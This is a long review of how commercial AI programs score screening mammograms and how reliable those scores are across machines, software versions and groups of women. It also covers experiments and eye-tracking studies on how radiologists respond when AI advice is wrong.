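On average, 8 women per 1,000 had cancer. A woman who scored 9 out of 10 was less likely than average to have it, and only a score of 10 raised the probability. The likelihood ratio was about 8 for a score of 10, about 0.6 for a 9 and about 0.12 for scores of 1 to 7. Differences between low scores mean very little. There were 15 cancers among women who scored 2 and 6 among those who scored 3, with about 11,000 women in each group.

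A flag is more likely to indicate cancer when the cut-off is stricter. Slightly more than 10% of mammograms with scores in the top 5% show a cancer, according to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian review. Calcifications were the most common finding in its high-scoring examinations without cancer, while screen-detected cancers most often appeared as a mass with spiky edges. Readers therefore have some reason to discount a high score more readily when it marks calcifications than when it marks a spiky mass.

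Most of the cancers with low scores in Norway were interval cancers, and some of those were probably invisible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. The AI had given 19 of them a low score. Even in hindsight, the radiologists found no sign of cancer in 12 of those 19, but they found at least some visible sign in the other 7.

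Google's AI flags mammograms instead of giving them a ten-point score. In the retrospective part of their study, Kelly and colleagues ran it on mammograms from 115,973 British women and followed them for 39 months, long enough to include cancers found at the next screening round. The AI flagged 6.5% of the women, and the first human reader recalled 5.5%. About 14% of the flagged women and about 14% of the recalled women had cancer, so a flag predicted cancer about as well as a recall by one reader.

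Among women attending for the first time, about 14% of those the AI flagged had cancer, compared with 8% of those the first reader wanted to recall. Readers have no earlier images of these women to compare with, and recall many more of them. A reader without earlier images therefore has reason to give this AI's result more weight than usual.

The AI can be right to flag an examination but mark the wrong place. When it flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases but the lesion in only 58%. When the mark was in the wrong place, a reader who saw nothing there would have had good reason to dismiss the alert and would have missed the cancer as a result.

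### Percentages and differences between women

Few studies plot a commercial program's percentages against observed cancer rates, but average scores allow a rougher check. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested iCAD's ProFound 3.1 on 22,673 screening examinations in Switzerland. On Siemens machines, the average score was 16.6 after adjustment for differences between the women, but only 0.6% of the women had a cancer found at screening or within a year. Read as a percentage chance of cancer, the average score would be more than 25 times too high.

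Lunit's scores also overstate the risk of cancer if they are read as probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* followed 116,495 Norwegian women through three screening rounds. Women who were never diagnosed with cancer had an average score of about 7 out of 100 in each of the first two rounds, yet fewer than 2% of the whole group had been diagnosed by the end. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a clinician would overestimate the risk.

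Kelly and colleagues drew calibration curves for women of different ages and ethnic groups. They concluded that the scores from Google's AI were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, and suggested adding a separate calibration step. The curves were similar across groups at the thresholds used in the study, but at higher thresholds the AI somewhat overstated the risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59. Some groups were too small to judge, such as women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers.

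Developers can calibrate a percentage if they set out to. HealthDay's *RSNA AI model tops breast density for predicting risk for breast cancer* (2025) describes a model that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer, and its developers calibrated the probabilities on an independent test set. But a five-year risk is little help in judging whether a mark on today's image is a cancer.

The evidence on breast density is better. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for 99,489 Norwegian examinations scored by Transpara 1.7. Of every 1,000 women with a score of 10, about 48 had cancer if their breasts were mostly fatty and 84 if their breasts were heterogeneously dense, the second-highest grade. The rate for extremely dense breasts was 59, but it is based on only 48 cancers. A score below 10 was also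 less reassuring for women with extremely dense breasts, of whom 2.9 per 1,000 had cancer, compared with 1.0 per 1,000 women with fatty breasts.

The review of high-scoring examinations, by contrast, found that women with high scores but no cancer had dense breasts more often than women with high scores and cancer, and inferred that AI is less accurate in dense tissue. Bergan and colleagues' counts support extra care when the program gives a dense breast a low score, but they do not support discounting a high score because the breast is dense.

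Other large studies have tested accuracy in subgroups, which is useful but does not show what a given score means. *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy among 136,700 women in British Columbia varied with breast density and the presence of calcifications or distorted tissue. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of Lunit's tomosynthesis program by demographic group, image type and tumour type in 163,449 American examinations.

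An AI system's threshold depends on the ages of the women used to set it. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set thresholds for three AI systems using only women aged 40 to 49, then applied them to women of all screening ages. The systems found 19% to 36% more cancers than with properly set thresholds, but their false-positive rates more than doubled or even tripled. With thresholds set on women aged 70 to 74, the systems produced fewer false positives but found fewer cancers.

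### Models that state their confidence in words

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. They can give a BI-RADS category, a confidence and a reason together, and a clinician might expect the three to support one another. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, tested whether they do in four small open models, two of them trained on medical data. For each mammogram, they asked each model for a category, a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option, and a one-sentence explanation.

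The category and the explanation usually agreed, but agreement did not mean they were correct. On one of the two image collections, both were wrong in 56% to 92% of BI-RADS answers, depending on the model. The best model there chose the correct category 42.4% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been correct 59.4% of the time. In one disagreement, a model correctly assigned a mammogram to Category 0, which means recall, but its explanation was that the breast looked normal, which would mean routine screening.

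The models' stated confidence depended little on the image. The researchers replaced mammograms with a blank picture or an unrelated photograph, or removed them, so that the right answer was "none of the above". One of the medical models, MedGemma-4B, never chose that answer on the BI-RADS question, and its confidence in the category it chose stayed at about 95. Shuffling the answer options and adding a few filler options changed 40% to 99% of answers for the same mammogram.

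These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the multiple-choice format may have caused some of the instability. The results also don't apply to Transpara or Lunit, which work differently and rank cancers well. But clinicians should give no weight to a confidence of 95 from such a model unless someone has checked such figures against diagnoses.

### The same score on another machine or in another year

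The same score can mean different things on different X-ray machines. Blum and colleagues compared three machines in one Swiss screening programme. Women screened on the Siemens and Philips machines had cancer at the same rate, about 6 per 1,000, but ProFound's median score was 10 on Siemens images and 3 on Philips images. Among cancers found at screening, the median was 75 on Siemens images and 28 on Philips images.

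With a threshold of 23 for both manufacturers, the program flagged 23.5% of Siemens examinations and 5.0% of Philips ones. It left 2 of 62 screen-detected cancers unflagged on Siemens images and 12 of 33 on Philips images. About 2.4% of women flagged on Siemens machines had cancer, compared with about 8% of those flagged on Philips machines. Readers in the screening programme did not know about these differences at first. A reader who had learned to ignore a score of 20 on Siemens images would have been wrong to do the same on Philips images.

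Using separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips cut the overall share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%. The program still did not flag 8 of the 33 cancers imaged on Philips machines, and this result may be optimistic because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations. They suspect that iCAD had trained the program on too few Philips images. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reported that the results of algorithms in its public mammography competition also varied with the maker of the machine and the clinical site.

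Even a software upgrade on the same mammography machine can change how many women an AI program would recall. Mia, a commercial program, was tested retrospectively on screening mammograms taken in the Grampian region of Scotland from 2016 to 2019. It would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in a month before the Hologic machines' software was upgraded, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia itself had not changed, and the human first readers' recall rate stayed roughly the same. The manufacturer had to set a much higher threshold for images taken after the upgrade than for those taken before it.

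This kind of change over time is called drift. Because of it, Kelly and colleagues also had to adjust the threshold of Google's AI during their London test, which covered 9,266 live cases. They attributed the drift to newer Hologic machines, more selective human readers and a change in the mix of women since 2016. In the older data, the AI had already flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the newer machines, compared with 6.3% on the previous Hologic model.

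The researchers had to correct the threshold before they knew who had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a guide. They wanted the AI's flag rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's recall rate. The new threshold met that target at one service, but at the other the AI still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader recalled. Extra flags add to arbitrators' work. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports from a companion study that arbitrators also overrule some correct flags.

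Updates to the AI also cause drift, though it isn't always harmful. When Larsen and colleagues compared Transpara 2.1 with version 1.7, the share of women scoring 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and women with that score had about the same chance of cancer as before. Individual women's scores changed much more. One woman with a 4 mm cancer went from 5 to 10. In all, 58 screen-detected cancers rose to the top score and 11 dropped below it.

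The newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists had found anyway. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%, while the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. It also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the women whom readers had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. High scores therefore coincided more often with both correct and mistaken recalls, which made them somewhat less informative about whether a recall was a false alarm.

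### Checking the program locally

Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, argues in a 2026 editorial that even experienced radiologists may overlook such changes once they are used to a program that performs well. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes her proposal that each institution regularly evaluate its AI on a separate dataset that represents its own population.

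A useful audit needs examinations from every machine the department uses, with a record of the software versions. It also needs each woman's AI score and eventual diagnosis, including for women the AI didn't flag. The diagnoses take longest to obtain because other hospitals often diagnose the interval cancers, up to three years later. The department depends on a cancer registry to learn about them.

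The small number of cancers is a bigger obstacle. A department that screens 10,000 women a year sees about 60 cancers. If its AI normally flags 85% of them, it will flag about 51 in an average year, but chance could make that anything from about 45 to 56. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, it would flag about 45, which could also happen by chance without any fall in sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each subgroup. They put this at 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the cancer detection rate in their own data it would take 20,000 or more.

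The share of women the AI flags is much quicker to check. A rise from 7% to 11% would stand out after about 1,000 examinations, and the 5.0% on the Swiss Philips machines would have been obvious within weeks. Departments can monitor this rate continuously and investigate any jump. Monitoring won't reveal every problem, because an AI can flag the usual number of women and still miss more of the cancers.

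A stored test set with many past cancers shortens the wait, since staff can rerun it whenever the AI is updated. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports repeated tests of a program called Celsus. Its sensitivity was 62% in the first test, below the claimed 72%, and 92% in the fourth, above the claimed 82%. But old images stay the same when a mammography machine receives new software, so testing on a stored set would not have revealed the problem in Grampian. To detect that kind of problem, a department needs new examinations and has to wait for the diagnoses.

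## Experiments in which readers received wrong AI advice

Screening cohorts show how often a program is wrong, but the readers in them usually didn't see its output. To learn how a software mistake changes a reader's decision, researchers show readers mammograms with incorrect output, using either the software's real mistakes or ones the researchers made up. Engineers and psychologists ran such experiments well before current AI.

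### Cancers that older software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the forerunner of today's programs, also marked suspicious areas. In one evaluation, an early product called R2 ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers, but it averaged two marks per case, so most were false alarms. In a British trial, 50 readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software and once without it. On average, the software made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity.

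The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases with many more missed cancers (*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, 2004). Of the 30 cancers in this set, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11 and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the software's marks. Nobody told them that the software had missed two-thirds of these cancers, about twice the share it had missed in the trial.

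The readers recalled 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without the software.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers recalled | 52% | 68% |
| Correctly marked cancers recalled | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place recalled | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers recalled | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 90% | 86% |

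Some of the unmarked cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. The gap remained after the researchers excluded six such cancers. The figures for the remaining unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The readers with the software also recalled fewer correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, although neither difference was statistically significant. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance caused the 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers, the missing marks would account for about 16 points of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers.

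Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. The reader may search the image less carefully, or may see the abnormality but dismiss it because the software did not mark it. The earlier trial gives some support to the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. The makers designed the software only to draw attention to areas of the image, but readers seem to have used it to judge those areas as well.

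Some readers didn't notice how badly the software was doing. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the British trial, in which every reader had read every case with and without the software. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. They fitted regression models to estimate how the software changed the chance of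 recall for each combination of ability and difficulty.

With the software, the 44 weaker readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six strongest readers' recall rate for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones.

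The second result is uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the group boundaries after seeing where the effects were. The six readers made at most 90 decisions on the 15 cancers, so the fall amounts to about 13 recalls. The six were also classed as the strongest because they did well without the software, which may have been partly luck. The researchers doubt that luck explains the result, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to their sensitivity. But they found no significant effect on these six readers when they analysed separately the cancers the software had marked correctly and those it had not, so the evidence linking the fall to wrong output is weak at best.

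### A supposed AI that suggested the wrong category

While the CAD readers had to interpret marks, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested more direct advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023): a suggested BI-RADS category, the same answer the reader had to give. They asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. No working AI was involved. According to Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed product.

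The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms. Among the next 40 it was wrong for 12, in random order.

| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

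Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that 22 of the 27 radiologists had read mammograms for only about a year or less, and that the other five were very experienced. The very experienced group gives the best indication of how screening readers might respond, but it is small. Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, they categorised between five and six correctly on average, while the inexperienced readers categorised two or three correctly.

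The inexperienced readers were also swayed the most when the AI suggested too high a category. In those cases, they averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the very experienced. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2.

The falls of 37 to 60 points presumably include both harm from wrong advice and the loss of help from right advice, because Dratsch and colleagues compared readings with wrong advice to readings with right advice and had none without AI. If a reader would have categorised 50% correctly alone, a fall from 80% to 20% would consist of 30 points of lost help and 30 points of harm. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been somewhat harder or easier than the rest.

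Choosing the wrong category doesn't always lead to the wrong decision. A reader who chooses Category 1 instead of 2 still sends the woman back to routine screening, but a reader who chooses Category 2 instead of 4 may miss a cancer. Both errors count equally in the percentages, which therefore can't be read as rates of missed cancer.

Sánchez explains that the suggestions in the first ten cases were all correct to make the system credible. An early mistake might have taught the readers to ignore the suggestions, and the experiment would then have measured their reaction to software they already distrusted. This partly resembles the clinic, where a reader who meets a wrong output has usually seen the program perform well. But the ten cases also made the system look more accurate than it later proved to be. The later suggestions were right 70% of the time, and a system with that accuracy would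 get its first ten cases right only about 3% of the time.

### Residents who changed their confidence or their plan

Advice can affect readers even when they don't change their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) studied ten radiology residents in Romania who had 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience. Each resident assessed 223 breasts without AI, giving each breast a BI-RADS category and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they reassessed the breasts with their first answers and the output of BreastView, a commercial program, to which the researchers had added no deliberate errors.

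The residents changed the category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. In 14.6% of readings they changed only their confidence. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The residents had to give a reason for every change. They chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" for 83.4% of the confidence-only changes, and said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked for only 5.5% of them.

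That 83.4% probably overstates how much the residents deferred to the AI. They could choose only between an overlooked finding, trust in the AI over their own judgement, and "other/unclear". No option fitted a resident who kept the category but felt surer because the AI agreed, and the nearest was trust in the AI. Agreement from a second source justifies some increase in confidence, but a smaller one if the AI and the resident tend to miss the same cancers. Looking at the images again could also have raised confidence, and Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that did so without AI.

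When the residents did change the category, they mostly moved in the AI's direction. When the AI had found nothing, they lowered 67 categories and raised 12. When its result was highly suspicious, they raised 63 and lowered 3. Two expert radiologists had agreed on a reference category for each breast. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the resident closer to that category and 80, more than a third, took the resident further away. By this standard, the AI helped more often than it misled, but the experts' opinion is a weaker test than a biopsy or follow-up.

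Before seeing the AI's output, the residents matched the experts' exact category in 46.6% of readings. The Cologne experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has no unaided score, but if its inexperienced readers would have done about as well alone, correct AI suggestions raised their score by about 33 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 27. These figures are only a rough guide because the two studies used different mammograms and reference standards.

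Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had a better comparison but no images. They used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional case reports (five benign, five intermediate and five malignant), which two breast radiologists checked and edited. Each report had two versions, one with a plausible "AI estimated malignancy risk" and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each estimate came with a short interpretation from the supposed AI.

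Twenty residents in Turkey were each randomly assigned one set of versions and assessed every case once. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were more advanced and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. All twenty chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

| Correct choice of what to do next | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
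| Early-stage residents, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced residents, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Across both groups, accuracy was 84.0% when the AI's estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. The residents' accuracy in choosing a category fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that drop could be due to chance. Some residents recognised what the report described but still followed the AI's estimate. Among answers with a correct category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% had a plan that followed the wrong estimate.

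Advanced residents were almost unaffected, unlike the very experienced radiologists in Cologne, who categorised fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A written report states the findings, so the resident only has to know what they mean, whereas a radiologist has to find and judge them on the image. The wrong estimates given to the residents were also far off and made up half of the total, and no run of correct estimates came first to build trust. The advanced residents distrusted the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents.

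Experience also protected readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience may matter less when the AI marks nothing, because the reader then has no specific place to check.

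### From the test set to the clinic

Experiments with different designs show that AI advice influences readers' judgments. In the Turkish study, residents were randomly shown either a right or a wrong estimate for the same case, so case difficulty can't explain the difference in their readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study in which breast radiologists were also susceptible to wrong AI output.

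The researchers chose how often the AI advice was wrong, so these experiments do not measure the rate of harm in practice, which depends on the software's actual error rate as well as on how readers respond. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave 92 radiologists wrong categories for 8 of 30 breasts, most of them wrong by a single step. The researchers avoided more errors, or larger ones, because they feared that readers would stop trusting the system.

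The harm from wrong advice depends partly on how often the program is wrong. Of 10,000 women screened, about 5 have a cancer that MammoScreen does not mark. If the missing mark lowered the chance that a reader finds such a cancer by 25 percentage points, as in the comparison by Alberdi and colleagues, readers would miss about one more cancer for every 10,000 women. Any cancers they found because of correct marks would count against that loss. This estimate is only an illustration, because the 25 points come from other software and may partly reflect differences between the readers. But it describes a much smaller problem than a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20%.

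Readers may also respond differently to wrong advice in the clinic, though it is hard to predict whether they would follow it more or less often. Frequent errors can make readers wary, and an experiment would then understate how much they rely on software that rarely fails. On the other hand, mistakes in the Cologne experiment could not harm patients, and people may check advice more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Clinical readers can also consult earlier mammograms and colleagues, but they have less time.

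Half the cases that Alberdi and colleagues used were cancers, and readers who expect many cancers may recall women more readily than they would in screening. The 21% and 46% are therefore poor estimates of the share of unmarked cancers that readers would find at work. The high proportion of cancers can't explain the gap between the two groups, though, because both read the same cases.

The effect of wrong advice also depends on which mammograms it is given for. Alberdi and colleagues used real failures of the software, which tended to occur on difficult cancers. Readers without the software missed about 43% of these cancers, compared with 10% of those it had marked correctly. A planted error can fall on an easy image, where following it can reduce the reader's accuracy more, but the reader is also more likely to notice it. Experiments with planted errors can't measure how these two effects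 balance for a program whose mistakes follow their own pattern.

### Bias or reasonable inference

Calling this a bias assumes that the readers should have known better. A reader in Cologne who had just seen ten correct suggestions had good reason to expect the eleventh to be correct. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record alone, gives a chance of 11 in 12, or about 92%. A radiologist with five months' experience who was unsure between two categories would be sensible to choose the one the system suggested.

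The results suggest that the inexperienced readers might have done better by copying the AI. Anyone who accepted all 40 later suggestions would have categorised 28 cases correctly, or 70%. If the published percentages apply to those 40 cases, the inexperienced readers scored about 62% overall, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. All three groups followed many wrong suggestions and rejected nearly a fifth of the correct ones. They had trouble telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, and being more sceptical of every suggestion would not have solved that.

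The effect of experience also fits this interpretation. Less skilled readers have weaker evidence of their own, so they should defer more than experts to a system with a good record. The difference between 19.8% and 45.5% therefore does not by itself show that beginners are more biased. People also defer to human advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

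Alberdi and colleagues raise the same possibility about missing marks. In the British trial, each set of 60 cases had 7 to 13 without marks, of which only one or two were cancers, so readers may have correctly learned that an unmarked case was probably healthy. In the new set, 9 of 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Readers may have kept relying on what they had learned because they didn't know the software had become less reliable. The same could happen in a clinic after an unnoticed change in its equipment.

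An AI program's good record justifies giving its advice weight, but not looking less carefully. A reader who searches the whole image and then defers to the AI has combined two sources of evidence, while one who cuts the search short has only the AI's. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which of these a reader did. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a Nottingham study with this limitation, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had missed. Dismissing a mass with spiky edges because the AI didn't mark it would be automation bias even if the program were right about nearly every woman.

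Nearly all women screened are healthy, so a long run of correct results is weak evidence that the program will mark a cancer when there is one. To judge how far to trust the absence of a mark, readers need to know how many cancers the program leaves unmarked and what those cancers look like.

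## Eye-tracking studies of readers using AI marks

Researchers use eye tracking to find out whether readers overlooked an unmarked cancer or saw it and dismissed it, because readers' answers alone do not show which happened.

### What an eye tracker records

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a typical eye tracker. It sits in front of the screen, shines two infrared lights at the reader's eyes and films the reflections. A computer uses the reflections to work out where on the screen the reader is looking.

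The eyes move in jumps, and people take in detail mainly during the pauses between them, called fixations. Dwell time is the total time spent looking at one area, such as a tumour. Coverage is the share of the breast that lies within a small circle around at least one fixation.

Researchers also use fixations to sort missed cancers into three kinds. In a search error, the reader never looks at the cancer. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for longer but still doesn't recall the woman. The cutoff between a brief look and a longer one is a convention, usually half a second or one second.

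An eye tracker records where readers look, but it can't show what they notice. A reader can spot a mass at the edge of vision, or look straight at a cancer without finding it suspicious. Recordings also have gaps. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues studied three radiologists reading chest X-rays. In one session, they captured enough of one radiologist's gaze on only 74 of 96 images.

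### Radiologists with an accurate AI

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read every examination without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara. When they opened an examination with Transpara, they immediately saw its risk category (low, intermediate, medium-high or very high), and they could click a button to see marks with region scores from 1 to 100.

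| Average result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Dwell time on the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Only the changes in AUC, coverage and dwell time were statistically significant. The AUC was calculated from the radiologists' suspicion ratings on a sliding scale, so its increase shows that they ranked the women better with AI. The evidence that they made better recall decisions is weaker.

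The radiologists did not look at the cancers sooner with AI. Their gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before they switched on the marks and 4.7% afterwards, so they seem to have begun with their usual search and then concentrated on the marked areas. With AI, their average reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds for low-risk examinations and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds for medium-high ones.

Missed cancers fell from 165 to 115 out of 900 readings. Going by the published percentages, search and recognition errors together roughly halved, from about 71 to 34, while decision errors fell only from about 94 to 81. This is consistent with the marks mainly helping radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise have overlooked, but the change in the mix of errors could be due to chance.

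Looking directly at less of the breast did not generally go with worse reading. In Gommers (2026), *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, the radiologist whose coverage fell most with AI, from 16.3% to 11.1% of the breast, found 67 of the 75 cancers with AI and 57 without it, and also wrongly recalled slightly fewer healthy women with AI. Even without AI, the radiologists looked directly at about a ninth of the breast. Earlier research had found that experienced radiologists cover less of an image than beginners but read it better.

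The AI alone, with an AUC of 0.99, did better than the radiologists using it. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School wrote that the readers could apparently have had more faith in this AI. By that standard, they relied on it too little, even though it had narrowed their search.

They could not have known how well the AI would do, however. It rated none of the 75 cancers as low risk, whereas in the Norwegian screening cohort a closely related version gave about 8% of cancers a score of 7 or less out of 10. The Dutch experiment therefore can't show what happens when the AI rates a cancer as low risk.

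### Readers whose AI missed a third of the cancers

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied 10 readers from the British National Health Service (NHS) screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, assessed them again with Lunit's software, which displayed every mark with a score of 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it and had marked something harmless in 14 of the 20 who did not.

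This is the Nottingham study in which median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. A typical reader found 10 of these 14 cancers unaided but only 5 or 6 with AI. Long experience did not prevent this, and it only partly protected the radiologists given wrong categories in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

The readers did better with AI when it had marked something harmless. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared 3 of the 14 healthy women unaided and 5 or 6 with AI. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, who also proposed the local audits, interpreted these results as showing good judgement about false marks but automation bias about missed cancers.

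Both changes may have happened because readers using AI became more reluctant to recall anyone, though. Of these 28 women, a typical reader recalled roughly 21 without AI and 14 with it. Such reluctance alone would make readers miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, even if they judged the false marks no better. With AI, readers still recalled most of the healthy women it had marked.

The changes in gaze were much smaller. For cancers the AI missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. For harmless findings the AI marked, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. The abstract and a passage Hall quotes from the full paper both link the shorter fixations to the harmless marks, although AuntMinnie links them to the missed cancers. According to the paper, correct AI output did not change how the readers fixated.

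### Whether a low percentage reassured the readers

One published example suggests why a false mark might lead to fewer recalls. A woman who remained free of cancer for three years had two AI marks with scores of 35% on the left breast and one of 10% on the right. Six of the ten readers marked something on her images for recall without AI, but only two did with the AI's marks on the screen.

The low percentages may have reassured the readers. They evidently did not treat 35% as the probability of cancer, because a woman with a 35% chance of cancer should certainly be recalled. They may have reasoned that a program able to display 95% would have done so if the area were really suspicious. That would be sensible with Lunit's scale, on which even healthy women have an average score of about 7.

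A single example is weak support for this hypothesis, especially as it may have been chosen because the change was so large. The readers might instead have become more reluctant to recall in general, or dropped a suspicion about an area that the AI had left unmarked. To find out, researchers would have to show the same marks to different readers with a high number, a low number or none.

The Dutch results support the idea only for the lowest scores. Gommers told RSNA that a low score probably reassured the radiologists, and they wrongly recalled women in the low-risk category in 10 of 564 readings with AI, compared with 35 without it. Seven of the 12 radiologists had wanted to recall the same woman in this category, but only two still did when they saw the AI's output. Intermediate scores, from 40 to 59, made almost no difference for healthy women. The radiologists recalled them in 41 of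 288 readings with AI and 38 without it.

An intermediate AI score may still have misled some radiologists about one woman with cancer. Eight recalled her without AI, but only four did with it. For the other three cancers rated intermediate, the total number of recalls rose by one.

### Did narrower search cause the missed cancers?

Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data explained the fall in sensitivity by showing that the readers' visual search had narrowed. Taib and colleagues also think that readers overlooked cancers because they put less effort into searching. The data fit this explanation but do not establish it.

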